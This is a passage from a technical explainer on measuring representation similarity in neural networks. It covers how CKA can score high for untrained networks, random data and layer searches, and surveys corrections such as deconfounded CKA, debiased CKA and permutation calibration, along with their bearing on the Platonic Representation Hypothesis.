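The columns more likely reflect the autoencoders' starting values. Even a dictionary of 4,096 random directions in 512 dimensions can rebuild any activation if the encoder finds suitable strengths and the penalty for using many features is weak. If all the autoencoders started from the same random columns and training moved them only a little, the columns would match regardless of the networks. Each encoder would still have to adapt to its own network, so it would fail on another one. The control with random noise fits this explanation, because an autoencoder that depended on the network's own features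 should have rebuilt the noise poorly.

This is a conjecture, since McCann doesn't say whether the autoencoders started from the same weights. One could test it by comparing each trained column with its starting direction, or by retraining the autoencoders from different seeds. Until someone does, the high decoder cosines shouldn't count as evidence that the networks share coordinates.

### Do independently trained networks share axes?

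If the rotation between two networks were completely random, a single unit in one network would resemble units in the other no more than a random mixture of units would. But the rotation may not be completely random, because Adam treats some axes differently from others, as described earlier. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) tests this most directly.

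One experiment ran 627 sentences through 12 language models from six families, including three models that aren't transformers, and recorded the residual stream or its equivalent. For each unit in one model, the researchers found the unit in another model whose activations correlated with it most strongly, then measured that pair's correlation on sentences not used in the search. They repeated this after randomly rotating one model's activations. Rotation doesn't change CKA, and it wouldn't change the average correlation either if the model's axes were arbitrary.

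| Pythia-160M compared with | Original axes | Randomly rotated axes |
|---|---|---|
| 12 other models, on average | 0.27 | 0.25 |

The correlation was higher with the original axes than with the rotated ones in all 12 comparisons. The average difference was 0.021, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.016 to 0.027. One of the 12 models, a Pythia-160M trained from another seed, had a somewhat higher correlation with the original axes than the other models did, at 0.30, but rotation lowered it by about as much.

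De Varda and colleagues found the same pattern when they matched units to recordings of human brain activity. After rotation, the average correlation fell from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another. Rotation also lowered the correlation, on average, when they matched units to labels for grammar and word meaning. Before the analysis, they removed the first token and any final punctuation or special token, because activations at those positions were orders of magnitude larger in most models and had inflated the results.

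The original axes are still far from the best. De Varda and colleagues searched for the rotation that maximised the match, and the resulting axes matched better than the original ones for every model and every target. They therefore call the original axes "partially canonical".

This result slightly contradicts McCann's claim that the rotation is uniformly random. De Varda and colleagues also compared seeds of five Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, including the 70-million-parameter version, the only size that both studies cover. At the end of training, the advantage of the original axes was between 0.009 and 0.017 for these five sizes. McCann tested the rotation matrix as a whole for a pattern, and such tests could easily miss an effect this small. A p-value near 1 means that McCann's test detected no departure from randomness, but it doesn't prove that there is none.

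The preference for certain axes develops mostly during training. Before training, the advantage averaged 0.003 across the five Pythia sizes, not clearly different from zero. It rose to 0.014 by step 143,000, with the largest increase after about step 30,000. De Varda and colleagues suggest that the preference may come from the feed-forward neurons. Each of these neurons passes through a nonlinear function separately, which makes networks more likely to develop similar individual neurons. If Adam causes a few neurons to supply most of the input to one residual axis, that axis would respond to the same things as those neurons. They haven't tested this explanation.

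The preference makes almost no practical difference for concept vectors. The test can match unit 17 in one network with unit 400 in the other, but the same-concept cosine always compares units with the same number. Even if every unit had a perfect match, the cosine would usually be near 0 until the units were put in the same order. The actual matches are weak, so reordering the units would help much less than fitting a rotation.

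### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* compares models fine-tuned from the same base, so their coordinates should largely agree. In each pair, one model was trained on clean data and the other on data in which 20 to 40% of the examples had typing errors, grammatical errors or wrong labels. The models were GPT-2, Qwen2-0.5B and Llama-2-7B, and the tasks were sentiment classification, question answering and translation into French. The paper reports linear CKA and a centred cosine between the two models' activations for the same input. The centred cosine compares activations rather than concept vectors, but like a same-concept cosine, it would fall if the axes rotated.

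In most cases, both scores were high in the early layers and lower in the later ones, and wrong labels lowered them most. With 40% wrong labels, Qwen2's accuracy on sentiment fell from 94.4% to 57.7%. In its last layer, CKA was 0.612 for reviews that both models classified the same way and 0.260 for reviews whose classification changed. Some of that difference is expected, because the two models disagreed on every review in the second group.

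Ordinary variation between runs doesn't explain the low CKA scores. Models fine-tuned on clean data from different seeds had a CKA of at least 0.890, compared with 0.11 to 0.42 for noisy training. But a single noisy run may not be typical, since three further Llama-2 runs with 40% wrong sentiment labels reached accuracies of 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2%.

The two scores probably agree here because the wrong labels change a high-variance direction, which affects both CKA and the cosine. In the later layers of a model trained to classify sentiment, the predicted label is likely to account for much of the variance. A change to a concept that accounts for little of the variance could have lowered its same-concept cosine without affecting CKA.

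Reinforcement learning can leave a model's representations almost unchanged, as measured by CKA. *PRISM* (Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) studied models with 3 to 24 billion parameters that were trained on about 27 billion tokens of selected text, a stage called mid-training, and then with reinforcement learning. Mid-training changed more than 90% of the weights, while reinforcement learning changed about 5%. In three models and on three kinds of input, CKA between the representations before and after reinforcement learning was above 0.998.

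A concept can disappear even when CKA is 0.998. By the earlier formula, with an effective dimension of 25, replacing a component that holds 0.9% of the variance with noise would lower CKA by 0.002, and many concepts may have less variance than that. The result from Runwal and colleagues therefore shows that the main arrangement survived, but we would need to compare the concept vectors themselves to know whether their directions did too. They probably mostly did, because the changes to the weights were sparse, although the longer reinforcement learning that Chan and colleagues studied did shift the axes.

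In *Capsule Lens*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026) tracked the directions of concepts through training. For each concept, they scaled the activation of every sample with that concept to length 1 and took the direction of the average as the concept's axis. They measured a concept's drift as 1 minus the cosine between its axes at two checkpoints. When they trained CLIP, a model that matches images with text, concepts changed throughout the network. Reinforcement learning on questions about images and on mathematics caused smaller changes, limited to certain concepts and layers. After training on mathematics, a few concepts became more concentrated around their axes in some layers, while most hardly changed.

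These findings are consistent with the high CKA in *PRISM*, but the drift isn't directly comparable to the same-concept cosines above. Tang and colleagues don't subtract the average over samples without the concept, so each axis includes the part that all activations share. Suppose this shared part has length 10 and the part specific to the concept has length 1. If the specific part turns by 90°, the axis moves from (10, 1, 0) to (10, 0, 1). The cosine between the two axes is 100/101, so the drift is only about 0.01, while the cosine between the two differences of means would be 0.

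Their validation suggests that this is a problem for images. They drew a region around each axis wide enough to contain all the samples used to fit it, then tested it on equal numbers of new samples with and without the concept. The regions contained about 94% of the new samples with the concept. But for images, only 50 to 55% of the samples inside a region had the concept, where chance is 50%. For concepts defined by particular words, the figure was 79%. A small drift in an image concept's axis could therefore mean only that the activations shared by all images changed little.

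### Does CKA rise while the cosine falls?

None of these studies follows both scores through training and finds CKA rising while a same-concept cosine falls. The formulas and the three-stage example in the previous section show that this can happen, and some experiments show parts of the pattern. Gangloff's vectors drifted across layers while the relations between them stayed stable. Xing and colleagues found high CKA between models, although in the pair they aligned, vectors for the same emotion were nearly perpendicular before rotation. Chan and colleagues report the closest case during training, but CKA stayed high rather than rising.

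The full pattern, in which CKA rises while the cosine falls, may also be uncommon because it requires a particular starting point. Two networks with different seeds have same-concept cosines near 0 from the beginning, so the cosine has no room to fall. If we compare a network with its own starting checkpoint, both scores begin at 1, so CKA has no room to rise. Two fine-tuned versions of one base model would be a better comparison. If they first trained on different tasks and then both trained on the same data, their arrangements could become more similar while their axes continued to drift apart.

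In a comparison across model sizes, the cosine can fall simply because the layers get wider. The average absolute cosine expected by chance between two unrelated directions is about 0.035 in 512 dimensions and 0.012 in 4,096. If larger models also had a higher CKA with each other, CKA would rise with size while the cosine fell, even if the concept vectors were unrelated at every size. Dividing each cosine by its chance level would remove this effect.

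## Why untrained networks can score near 1.0

As layers get wider, the CKA between two untrained networks moves closer to 1, even though the cosine between unrelated vectors moves closer to 0. The networks have unrelated random weights, but they receive the same inputs. A wide random layer roughly preserves the distances between its inputs, so both networks arrange them in much the same way.

*Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (Cui, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from the first layer of ResNet-18, a common image classifier. On 20 photographs from CIFAR-10, two randomised copies of the network had a CKA of 0.99. A copy trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, had a CKA of only 0.95 with its fine-tuned version. Cui and colleagues made the randomised copies by adding strong noise to every weight of the trained network,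 not by initialising new networks, but the noise should have destroyed most of what the network had learned.

### Four comparisons

"CKA under random initialisation" can mean several things, and a value near 1.0 has a different meaning in each.

| Comparison | What a CKA near 1.0 means | Same-concept cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Two untrained networks | Both pass on the arrangement of the inputs in the same way | Near 0 |
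| Two layers of one untrained network | The layers in between hardly change the arrangement | Near 1 if most of the activation passes through unchanged; near 0 if each layer applies a new random map |
| A trained network and its own starting point | Training kept the largest differences between inputs; weaker concepts may have changed | Anywhere from 0 to 1, because the axes start out the same but can drift |
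| Two networks trained from different seeds | The networks agree on the main arrangement, because of training, the inputs or both | Near 0 |

Kornblith and colleagues plotted the first two comparisons separately, along with the CKA between untrained and trained networks.

In the third comparison, the meaning of a high score also depends on whether the network started from random weights. In *An analysis of the transfer learning of convolutional neural networks*, Gonthier, Gousseau and Ladjal (2020) fine-tuned a network pretrained on ImageNet to recognise styles of painting, and confirmed with CKA that its early layers hardly changed. A high score here means that the network kept features it had learned from ImageNet. If it had started from random weights, the same score would mean that training had hardly changed the arrangement those weights produced.

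### A random layer keeps the arrangement of its inputs

The simplest case is two layers that each apply their own random linear map to the same inputs. Let X be the centred inputs, with one row per input, and let K = XXᵀ be their Gram matrix. Each layer has p units and multiplies X by its own weight matrix W, whose entries are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/p.

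After this step, the dot product between inputs i and j is a sum over p units. Each unit adds an independent random number with mean Kᵢⱼ/p, so the sum has mean Kᵢⱼ. Its variance is

(KᵢᵢKⱼⱼ + Kᵢⱼ²)/p,

which shrinks as the layer gets wider. Both layers therefore have nearly the same Gram matrix as the inputs.

To get CKA, we need the inner product of the two layers' Gram matrices and the norm of each. The layers' random errors are independent, so they cancel on average in the inner product. Its expected value is the sum of all the Kᵢⱼ², which equals Σλ², where the λs are the sums of squares along the inputs' principal components. The errors don't cancel in the norms, because squaring makes every error positive. Adding the variances over all pairs of inputs gives an expected squared norm of

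Σλ² + (Σλ² + (Σλ)²)/p = Σλ² · (1 + (D + 1)/p),

where D = (Σλ)²/Σλ² is the effective dimension of the inputs. Dividing the expected inner product by the expected squared norm gives

CKA ≈ 1 / (1 + (D + 1)/p).

This is a ratio of averages, not the average of the ratio, but the two are close in wide layers. The result depends on how the effective dimension compares with the width:

| Width of the layer | D = 10 | D = 100 | D = 500 |
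|---|---|---|---|
| 64 units | 0.85 | 0.39 | 0.11 |
| 768 units | 0.986 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| 4,096 units | 0.997 | 0.98 | 0.89 |

These two untrained layers are the clearest case of CKA disagreeing with the same-concept cosine, which is near 0 here. If v is a concept vector in the inputs, the first layer turns it into vW₁ and the second into vW₂, and these point in independent random directions. With 768 units, the standard deviation of their cosine is 0.036. For instance, suppose both layers receive network A's activations for the four sentences about soup and film. Then D is 25/17, or 1.47, so CKA is about 0.997, but the two sentiment vectors are almost at right angles.

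The cosines between concepts agree across the two layers because each layer roughly preserves the angles in its inputs. Two concepts at right angles in the inputs have a cosine of 0, give or take 0.036, in either layer.

Untrained networks would pass even the held-out rotation test. Both layers nearly preserve lengths and angles, so a single rotation maps one onto the other. If we fit that rotation on enough inputs, it will also align held-out concepts that lie within the directions those inputs cover. A high cosine after rotation is therefore evidence that two networks represent a concept the same way relative to other inputs, but that similarity may come from the inputs themselves.

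### Nonlinear and deep networks

Real layers are nonlinear, but a similar argument applies when they are wide. Suppose each unit computes w·x with its own random weights w and replaces negative results with 0, a function called ReLU. For any two inputs, we can multiply each unit's two activations and average the products over the units. As the layer gets wider, this average approaches a value that depends on the two inputs and the distribution of the weights, but not on the seed. Two such layers therefore produce outputs with nearly the same Gram matrix, and the same argument applies to the next layer.

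Lee and colleagues showed in 2018 that infinitely wide untrained networks are Gaussian processes, which are random functions whose behaviour depends only on a table of similarities between inputs. For a fixed depth and a fixed set of inputs, the CKA between two untrained networks with the same architecture approaches 1 at every layer as the width grows.

At finite widths, the errors build up with depth. In a stack of random linear layers of equal width, each layer adds roughly (D + 1)/p to the denominator of the formula. With 768 units and D = 10, increasing the depth from one layer to ten would lower the score from 0.986 to about 0.87.

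Depth can also change the effective dimension, in either direction. Random ReLU layers gradually turn all activation vectors towards a common direction. One might expect this to lower D, but centring removes the part that all the vectors share, so D depends on the differences that remain. For two inputs with a cosine of c, the cosine after one very wide ReLU layer is

(√(1 − c²) + c(π − arccos c))/π.

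In network A, the vector for the wonderful soup sentence has cosines of 0.6, −0.6 and −1 with the vectors for the other three sentences. One random layer changes these to 0.68, 0.08 and 0, and a second to 0.73, 0.36 and 0.32. The vectors move closer together, but the distances between them become more equal. D rises from 1.47 to 1.81 and then to 2.00, and after many layers it approaches 3, the maximum for four centred points.

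These four vectors all have the same length. When vectors differ in length, ReLU layers with the usual weight scaling preserve the lengths while their directions converge. Length then becomes the main difference between inputs, and D falls towards 1. Two very deep untrained networks could have a CKA near 1 only because the same inputs have the longest vectors in both.

### First layers resemble random ones

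The first layers of image networks come closest to the simple case. Sharon and Dar (2024) report in *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* that in Kornblith and colleagues' image classifiers, the first layer of a trained network had a CKA slightly above 0.8 with that of an untrained one, even though trained networks were generally much less similar to untrained ones than to each other.

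Sharon and Dar found even higher values when they trained ResNet-18 for 4,000 epochs (passes through the data) with a small constant learning rate. They compared each layer with itself at many points in training, using 2,048 test images. Late in training, the first layer's CKA with its own initial state was close to 1, and its CKA with a fresh random initialisation was only marginally lower. Most of the similarity therefore came from the inputs and the architecture, not from the run's own starting weights.

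Late in training, after the network had fitted its training data perfectly, the first layer became more similar to a random layer than it had been when the network did best on test images. This happened only in sufficiently wide convolutional networks trained with Adam, not in networks trained with plain gradient descent or in vision transformers. The effect disappeared when Sharon and Dar changed a setting that effectively turned off Adam's rescaling of the updates.

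Sharon and Dar concluded that the first layer's task-specific features changed significantly during training, even though its CKA with a random layer was high. They trained linear classifiers on the layer's activations from different points in training, then measured how often pairs of these classifiers agreed on images blended from training photographs. The agreement varied much more than CKA did.

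Fitting a rotation gives a similar result. Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, aligned image networks from different seeds with a Procrustes rotation and measured how well their activations then correlated. The early layers aligned well before training, and training barely changed the alignment or reduced it. Kapoor and colleagues attribute this to early convolutional layers being almost linear functions of the image, even with random weights.

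In later layers, alignment did increase, but almost entirely within the first epoch, long before the networks reached their best accuracy. In Pythia language models, alignment peaked after about 8 to 10 billion tokens, but the models kept getting better at predicting text up to 300 billion. Trained networks can therefore become highly similar early in training and keep learning without a further rise in the score.

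Some high scores at initialisation come from the choice of activations. Kapoor and colleagues used the activations of a special token in a vision transformer that collects information about the whole image. Two untrained networks aligned unusually well on this token, which they think is probably an artefact of how the position codes and weights are initialised.

Kornblith and colleagues also found that CKA between trained networks approaches 1 as layers get wider, and that early layers approach it at smaller widths than later ones. They conclude that wider networks learn more similar representations. That may be true, but the random-layer formula predicts that CKA rises with width even without training. Measuring CKA between untrained networks at each width would show how much of the rise comes from learning.

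### Untrained language models score lower

Untrained language models can score well below 1. Parra (2026), in *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, trained GPT-2 small, a 768-unit language model with 12 blocks, on children's stories and separately on each of four kinds of computer code, using five seeds for each kind of text. Parra then ran 243 English sentences through these 25 models and two untrained ones. The untrained models had an average CKA of 0.67 with each other over the last eight blocks.

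The effective dimension of the untrained models was 83 in the first block and 62 in the last. At these values, the formula gives about 0.9 for a single random layer with 768 units. The measured score of 0.67 is probably lower because errors build up over many layers, and between four and five layers' worth of error would account for it. The score comes from only one pair of untrained models, so the true average could also be somewhat higher or lower.

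In *The Platonic Defense*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) found almost no similarity between untrained networks using a different score, centred kernel nearest-neighbour alignment (CKNNA), a variant of CKA that considers only pairs of inputs that are near neighbours. They compared eight image encoders with different architectures and training methods, including DINOv2 and CLIP. The trained encoders agreed substantially, while randomly initialised versions of the same architectures scored below 0.01. Chen and colleagues conclude that the agreement comes from learning and not from the architecture.

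This result doesn't conflict with a CKA near 1 between untrained networks, because CKA depends mostly on large distances. A random linear layer with 768 units changes each squared distance by about 5%. This hardly affects CKA, but it can completely reorder an image's nearest neighbours if hundreds of other images are almost equally far away. The encoders also had different architectures, so even infinitely wide versions wouldn't necessarily have the same Gram matrix. The result is good evidence that these encoders learned to agree on near neighbours, but their untrained versions could still have high linear CKA.

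### Deconfounded CKA

Cui and colleagues treat the similarity of the inputs as a confounder, a common cause that makes two networks look alike, and try to subtract it. Their score, deconfounded CKA, takes three steps:

1. Calculate the Gram matrix K₀ of the raw inputs, such as the pixels of each image.
2. For each network's Gram matrix K, find the number α that makes K − αK₀ as small as possible, and keep the remainder.
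3. The remainder can have negative eigenvalues, which a Gram matrix never has. Set these to zero and calculate CKA between the two results.

If we leave out the change to the eigenvalues and centre all the matrices, the score is a partial correlation:

(r₁₂ − r₁₀r₂₀) / √((1 − r₁₀²)(1 − r₂₀²)),

where r₁₂ is the CKA between the networks, and r₁₀ and r₂₀ are each network's CKA with the inputs. For the two random linear layers, r₁₀ and r₂₀ are both about 1/√(1 + (D + 1)/p). Their product equals r₁₂, so the numerator is 0 and the subtraction removes the entire similarity.

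In the example with 20 photographs, the correction lowered the score of the randomised pair from 0.99 to 0.43 and that of the trained pair from 0.95 to 0.72. The trained pair now scores higher, as expected. The 0.43 may not indicate any real similarity, because the correction sets negative eigenvalues to zero, which raises the score. For two large, independent matrices of symmetric random noise, this raises the cosine from near 0 to about 0.36.

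Cui and colleagues also tested whether the scores can distinguish trained networks from random ones. They made 50 random networks by adding noise to an ImageNet network's weights, and another 50 by shuffling its weights within each layer. They compared the original ImageNet network with 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives the share of these trained pairs that scored above the 95% range for random pairs.

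| Block of ResNet-18 | CKA (noise / shuffled) | Deconfounded CKA (noise / shuffled) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| 2 | 94% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| 3 | 0% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| 4 | 0% / 28% | 100% / 100% |
| 5 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 4% |
| 6 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 2% |
| 7 and 8 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

The correction helps in blocks 2 to 4 but hardly at all after that. In the last three blocks, the trained pairs scored far below the random ones, with or without the correction. Cui and colleagues suggest that the deeper layers really do differ, because ImageNet and CIFAR-10 have such different classes. The correction may also work less well in those layers, because it assumes that input similarity adds to whatever else the network represents.

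The correction can fail after a single nonlinear layer. Suppose two very wide untrained ReLU layers receive the four sentences from network A. Subtracting the input similarity removes sentiment and topic, leaving only a contrast created by the ReLU, which separates the sentences about the wonderful soup and the awful film from the other two. This contrast is the same in both layers, so deconfounded CKA is 1 even though neither layer has learned anything.

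The correction can also remove some of what a network has learned. If photographs of ships tend to have similar pixels because of the blue water, a network that learns to group ships together will partly reproduce the input similarity, and the subtraction will remove that part. If a layer copies its inputs exactly, the subtraction leaves nothing, so the layer's score is undefined.

Cui and colleagues also tried subtracting the similarity in the previous layer instead of in the inputs. This raised the share of trained pairs detected against shuffled networks from 4% to 78% in block 5, but lowered the share detected against noisy networks from 100% to 42% in block 4. They point out that this version discards the contributions of all earlier layers, so it eventually can't show whether two networks function alike.

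Their evidence from language models is harder to interpret. They fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model, on sentence pairs in English, Spanish, Polish or Russian, and expected languages less similar to English to change the model more. The rank correlation between a language's similarity to English and the fine-tuned model's similarity to its pretrained state was −0.36 with CKA and 0.92 with deconfounded CKA. But XLM-RoBERTa had already learned from all four languages, so it isn't clear that fine-tuning on Russian should change it more than fine-tuning on English.

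### The gap to an untrained network

A more direct control is to measure CKA for untrained networks with the same architecture on the same inputs. The gap between the trained and untrained scores is the evidence of learning. Everything else has to match, including the layer, token position and kernel. Unlike deconfounded CKA, this comparison also accounts for what random nonlinear layers do to the inputs. A permutation null can't replace this control, because shuffling the inputs destroys the arrangement that untrained networks share.

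The baseline for comparing two networks trained from different seeds is the CKA between two untrained networks with different seeds. When comparing a trained network with its own starting point, we also need the trained network's CKA with a fresh untrained network, as in Sharon and Dar's experiment. If the two scores are equal, the trained network is no more similar to its own starting point than to another random one.

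Parra's results show how the untrained baseline changes the interpretation of trained scores. The untrained score is 0.674. Each trained score below is the average CKA between seeds over the last eight blocks.

| Training text | CKA between seeds | Gap to untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Children's stories | 0.899 | 0.225 |
| Machine code | 0.859 | 0.185 |
| C | 0.811 | 0.137 |
| Python | 0.714 | 0.040 |
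| Assembly | 0.687 | 0.013 |

The assembly models' CKA of 0.687 on the English sentences is only 0.013 higher than that of an untrained pair. With just one untrained pair as the baseline, that gap could easily be chance, so the score is weak evidence that the models learned similar representations of the sentences.

A large gap doesn't show what the networks learned. The models trained on machine code agreed almost as well as those trained on stories, but they had an effective dimension of only about three, so they may share little more than a few dominant directions. Parra also used RSA to compare each model with brain recordings of people reading the same sentences. The models trained on stories reached a correlation of 0.14, while those trained on machine code stayed at or below 0.07, about the same as untrained models.

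The gap can also be negative, as it was for Cui and colleagues' 20 photographs. This is still evidence that training changed the networks, but training made them less alike on these inputs. A gap of zero doesn't rule out learning, because a concept with little variance can appear or disappear without visibly changing CKA.

If the untrained score is already 0.99, training can raise it by at most 0.01. Inputs with a higher effective dimension would leave more room for an increase because they lower the untrained score.

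## High scores from few inputs, wide layers and searching over layers

Two tables of independent random numbers, each with 512 inputs and 4,096 units, have a CKA of about 0.89. Unlike untrained networks, the tables don't even share inputs. They score high only because they have few inputs compared with units.

### Independent data scores about d/(d + n)

Suppose X and Y each have n inputs and d units, filled with independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Each diagonal entry of X's Gram matrix is the dot product of an input's row with itself, which is a sum of d squares and so is about d. Each off-diagonal entry is the dot product of two different rows, which has mean 0 and variance d. The same is true of Y.

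To get CKA, we multiply matching entries of the two matrices. The diagonals contribute about d² for each input, or nd² in total. The off-diagonal products are as often negative as positive, so they cancel on average. They don't cancel in the squared norm of either matrix, where the roughly n² off-diagonal entries add about d each. This gives

CKA ≈ nd² / (nd² + n²d) = d/(d + n).

Random inputs to a wide layer are all nearly the same distance apart, so any two such layers arrange their inputs in nearly the same way. For layers of different widths, the chance level is √(d₁/(d₁ + n) · d₂/(d₂ + n)).

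| Inputs | 512 units | 4,096 units |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| 4,096 | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| 50,000 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

The cosine's chance level, by contrast, falls with width. So if we compared larger and larger models on the same 512 inputs, CKA could rise while the cosine fell, even if every activation were random.

In *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) compared a random table of 1,024 inputs and 1,024 units with other random tables of 10 to 250,000 units. Ordinary CKA rose steadily with the number of units. By the formula, it should rise from 0.07 to 0.71, and it could approach 1 only if both tables had many more than 1,024 units.

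### The chance level depends on effective dimension

Real activations vary mostly along a few directions, so their chance level is usually much lower than d/(d + n). Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the exact average of linear CKA over all ways of shuffling the inputs of one network:

average shuffled CKA = √(D_X · D_Y) / (n − 1),

where D_X and D_Y are the effective dimensions of the two representations on these n inputs.

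To derive it, let K and L be the centred Gram matrices. Shuffling changes their inner product but not their norms. The average of L over all shuffles has one value along its diagonal and another everywhere else. Its rows still add up to zero, so it must be tr(L)/(n − 1) times the centring matrix H. The inner product of this average with K is tr(K)tr(L)/(n − 1). Dividing by the norms gives the result, because D_X is tr(K)²/||K||². For independent random data, D is about d(n − 1)/(d + n), which gives d/(d + n) again.

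With 512 inputs and an effective dimension of 25, the chance level is 25/511, or about 0.05, even in a layer with 4,096 units. The chance level is much higher when CKA compares a few concept vectors. For six emotion vectors, the number compared by Xing and colleagues, an effective dimension of 3 would give a chance level of 3/5, or 0.6.

The example with four sentences about soup and film also has a high chance level. Networks A and C each have an effective dimension of 1.47, so the average shuffled CKA is 1.47/3, or 0.49, slightly above the actual score of 0.47. The 24 ways to pair one network's sentences with the other's give six scores, four times each: 0.06, 0.24, 0.24, 0.47, 0.94 and 1. Half of all pairings therefore score at least as high as the correct one. Even the CKA of 1 between networks A and B would occur in 4 of 24 pairings. We built these networks to represent the same two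 properties, but four inputs are too few for CKA to provide evidence that they do.

### Correcting for the number of inputs

The chance agreement comes from the diagonals, so the remedy is to leave them out. Song and colleagues derived an estimator of HSIC that does this. Let K̃ and L̃ be the uncentred Gram matrices with zeros on the diagonal, and let **1** be a column of ones. Then

HSICᵤ = [tr(K̃L̃) + (**1**ᵀK̃**1**)(**1**ᵀL̃**1**)/((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2 · **1**ᵀK̃L̃**1**/(n − 2)] / (n(n − 3)).

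The first term multiplies matching off-diagonal entries. The other two terms centre the matrices without using any input's dot product with itself. Ordinary centring would spread those dot products over the whole matrix. For unrelated representations, the estimator averages exactly 0. Corrected CKA, also called debiased or unbiased CKA, uses this estimator in all three places in the CKA formula. It needs at least four inputs and can be negative.

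For networks A and C, the three terms in the brackets are 28, 66.7 and −100, which add up to −5.3. For either network compared with itself, they are 172, 66.7 and −100, which add up to 138.7. Corrected CKA between A and C is therefore −5.3/138.7, or −0.04, instead of 0.47. It is still 1 between A and B.

Kornblith and colleagues added the correction in an updated version of their 2019 paper, but Murphy and colleagues note that later publications have continued to use ordinary CKA. Murphy's group compared two image classifiers with brain scans of three people looking at 720 pictures. Ordinary CKA was only slightly higher with the correct pairing of pictures than after shuffling. Corrected CKA was about 0 after shuffling and small but positive with the correct pairing. It also showed a known pattern that ordinary CKA had hidden, in which early visual areas resemble early layers and later areas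 resemble later layers.

Shuffled brain data and random numbers of the same shape gave different ordinary CKA scores. Murphy and colleagues suggest that these scores partly reflect a pattern found in all brain responses. A simpler explanation, based on the shuffling formula, is that shuffled recordings keep their effective dimension, while random numbers have a higher one and therefore a higher chance level.

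Corrected CKA can also be too low, if the available units are only a small sample. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, show that it then comes out at about

true CKA / √((1 + (D_X − 1)/p_X)(1 + (D_Y − 1)/p_Y)),

where p_X and p_Y are the numbers of units recorded and the Ds are the effective dimensions of the full populations. With 200 units from each of two populations that have 300 dimensions and a true CKA of 1, the corrected score would be only 0.40. Their own estimator also leaves out products that pair a unit with itself, and in simulations it came close to the true value.

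This second correction is better suited to electrodes that reach a few hundred neurons out of millions than to a layer whose units we can all record. In the simulations, both populations receive the same inputs through independent random weights, as two untrained linear layers do. The estimator gives such layers a score near 1 at any width because it estimates the similarity of infinitely wide versions of them.

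The corrections leave some bias, because a ratio of unbiased estimates is not generally unbiased. Chun and colleagues found this remaining error to be much smaller than the error from sampling few units.

### Calibrating a score by shuffling

Each similarity score would need its own correction of this kind. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, instead estimate the chance level by shuffling, which works for any score:

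1. Calculate the score s with the correct pairing of inputs.
2. Shuffle the rows of one activation matrix and recalculate the score. Repeat this K times, for example 200.
3. Put s and the K shuffled scores in order. For a 5% significance level, take the score 95% of the way up as the threshold τ. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st of 201 scores.
4. Rescale the score to (s − τ)/(1 − τ), and set negative results to 0.

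A raw score of 0.90 becomes 0.09 if the threshold is 0.89, but 0.89 if the threshold is 0.05. A perfect score stays at 1. The p-value is (1 + the number of shuffled scores at least as high as s) / (K + 1). The method takes little compute for CKA because one can shuffle the rows and columns of the finished Gram matrix without recalculating any dot products.

The test assumes that any input could have been paired with any other. If the inputs include several sentences from each of many documents, unrestricted shuffling also breaks up the documents, and the threshold may be too low. Gröger and colleagues recommend restricting the shuffling in such cases, for instance by shuffling only within each group.

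### The best of many layer pairs

Researchers often don't know which layers of two models correspond, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. For models with 32 and 24 layers, this is the highest of 768 scores. The more layers the models have, the more likely it is that at least one score will be high by luck. A threshold calculated for a single pair of layers is therefore too low for the maximum.

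Gröger and colleagues repeat the whole search for each shuffle. They apply the same shuffle to every layer of one model, recalculate the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest, then set the threshold from these maxima. Using one shuffle for all layers matters because neighbouring layers are similar, so their scores tend to be high or low together.

With many inputs, searching over layers raises the highest corrected CKA score very little by chance. Shi and colleagues show that the corrected score has a standard deviation of √(2/(n(n − 3))) after shuffling, or about 0.0014 for 1,024 inputs. The best of 1,000 independent layer pairs would typically be only about 0.005 above zero. With 20 inputs, the same search would reach about 0.25. Searching is a larger problem for ordinary CKA, because its chance level differs from layer to layer and a search tends to favour layers with a high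 effective dimension.

### Do larger models converge?

These corrections matter most for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. The hypothesis is that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared model of reality, even if some learn from images and others from text. Larger models are usually wider and deeper, so their raw similarity scores could rise even if their representations don't converge.

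Gröger and colleagues retested the hypothesis on 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. They ran 1,024 images and their matching texts through each pair and took the highest score over all layer pairs. Then they calculated how strongly this score correlated with the language model's capability.

| Score | Correlation before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
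| RBF CKA | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Corrected CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Neighbour overlap | 0.85 | 0.84 |

Neighbour overlap is the average share of an input's ten nearest neighbours that are the same in both networks. Its chance level is 10/1,023 regardless of layer width, so calibration hardly changes the measured overlap. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are close together but not on the overall arrangement. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

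The table shows trends, not amounts of similarity. All 204 pairs were still more similar than chance by both CKA and neighbour overlap. Neighbour overlap can also be low even when it follows a clear trend. Shi and colleagues measured it between vision and language models on captioned photographs and found a median of 0.091 with 256 photographs and 0.0085 with 16,384. With more photographs, the ten nearest neighbours are closer to the input, so the test becomes stricter.

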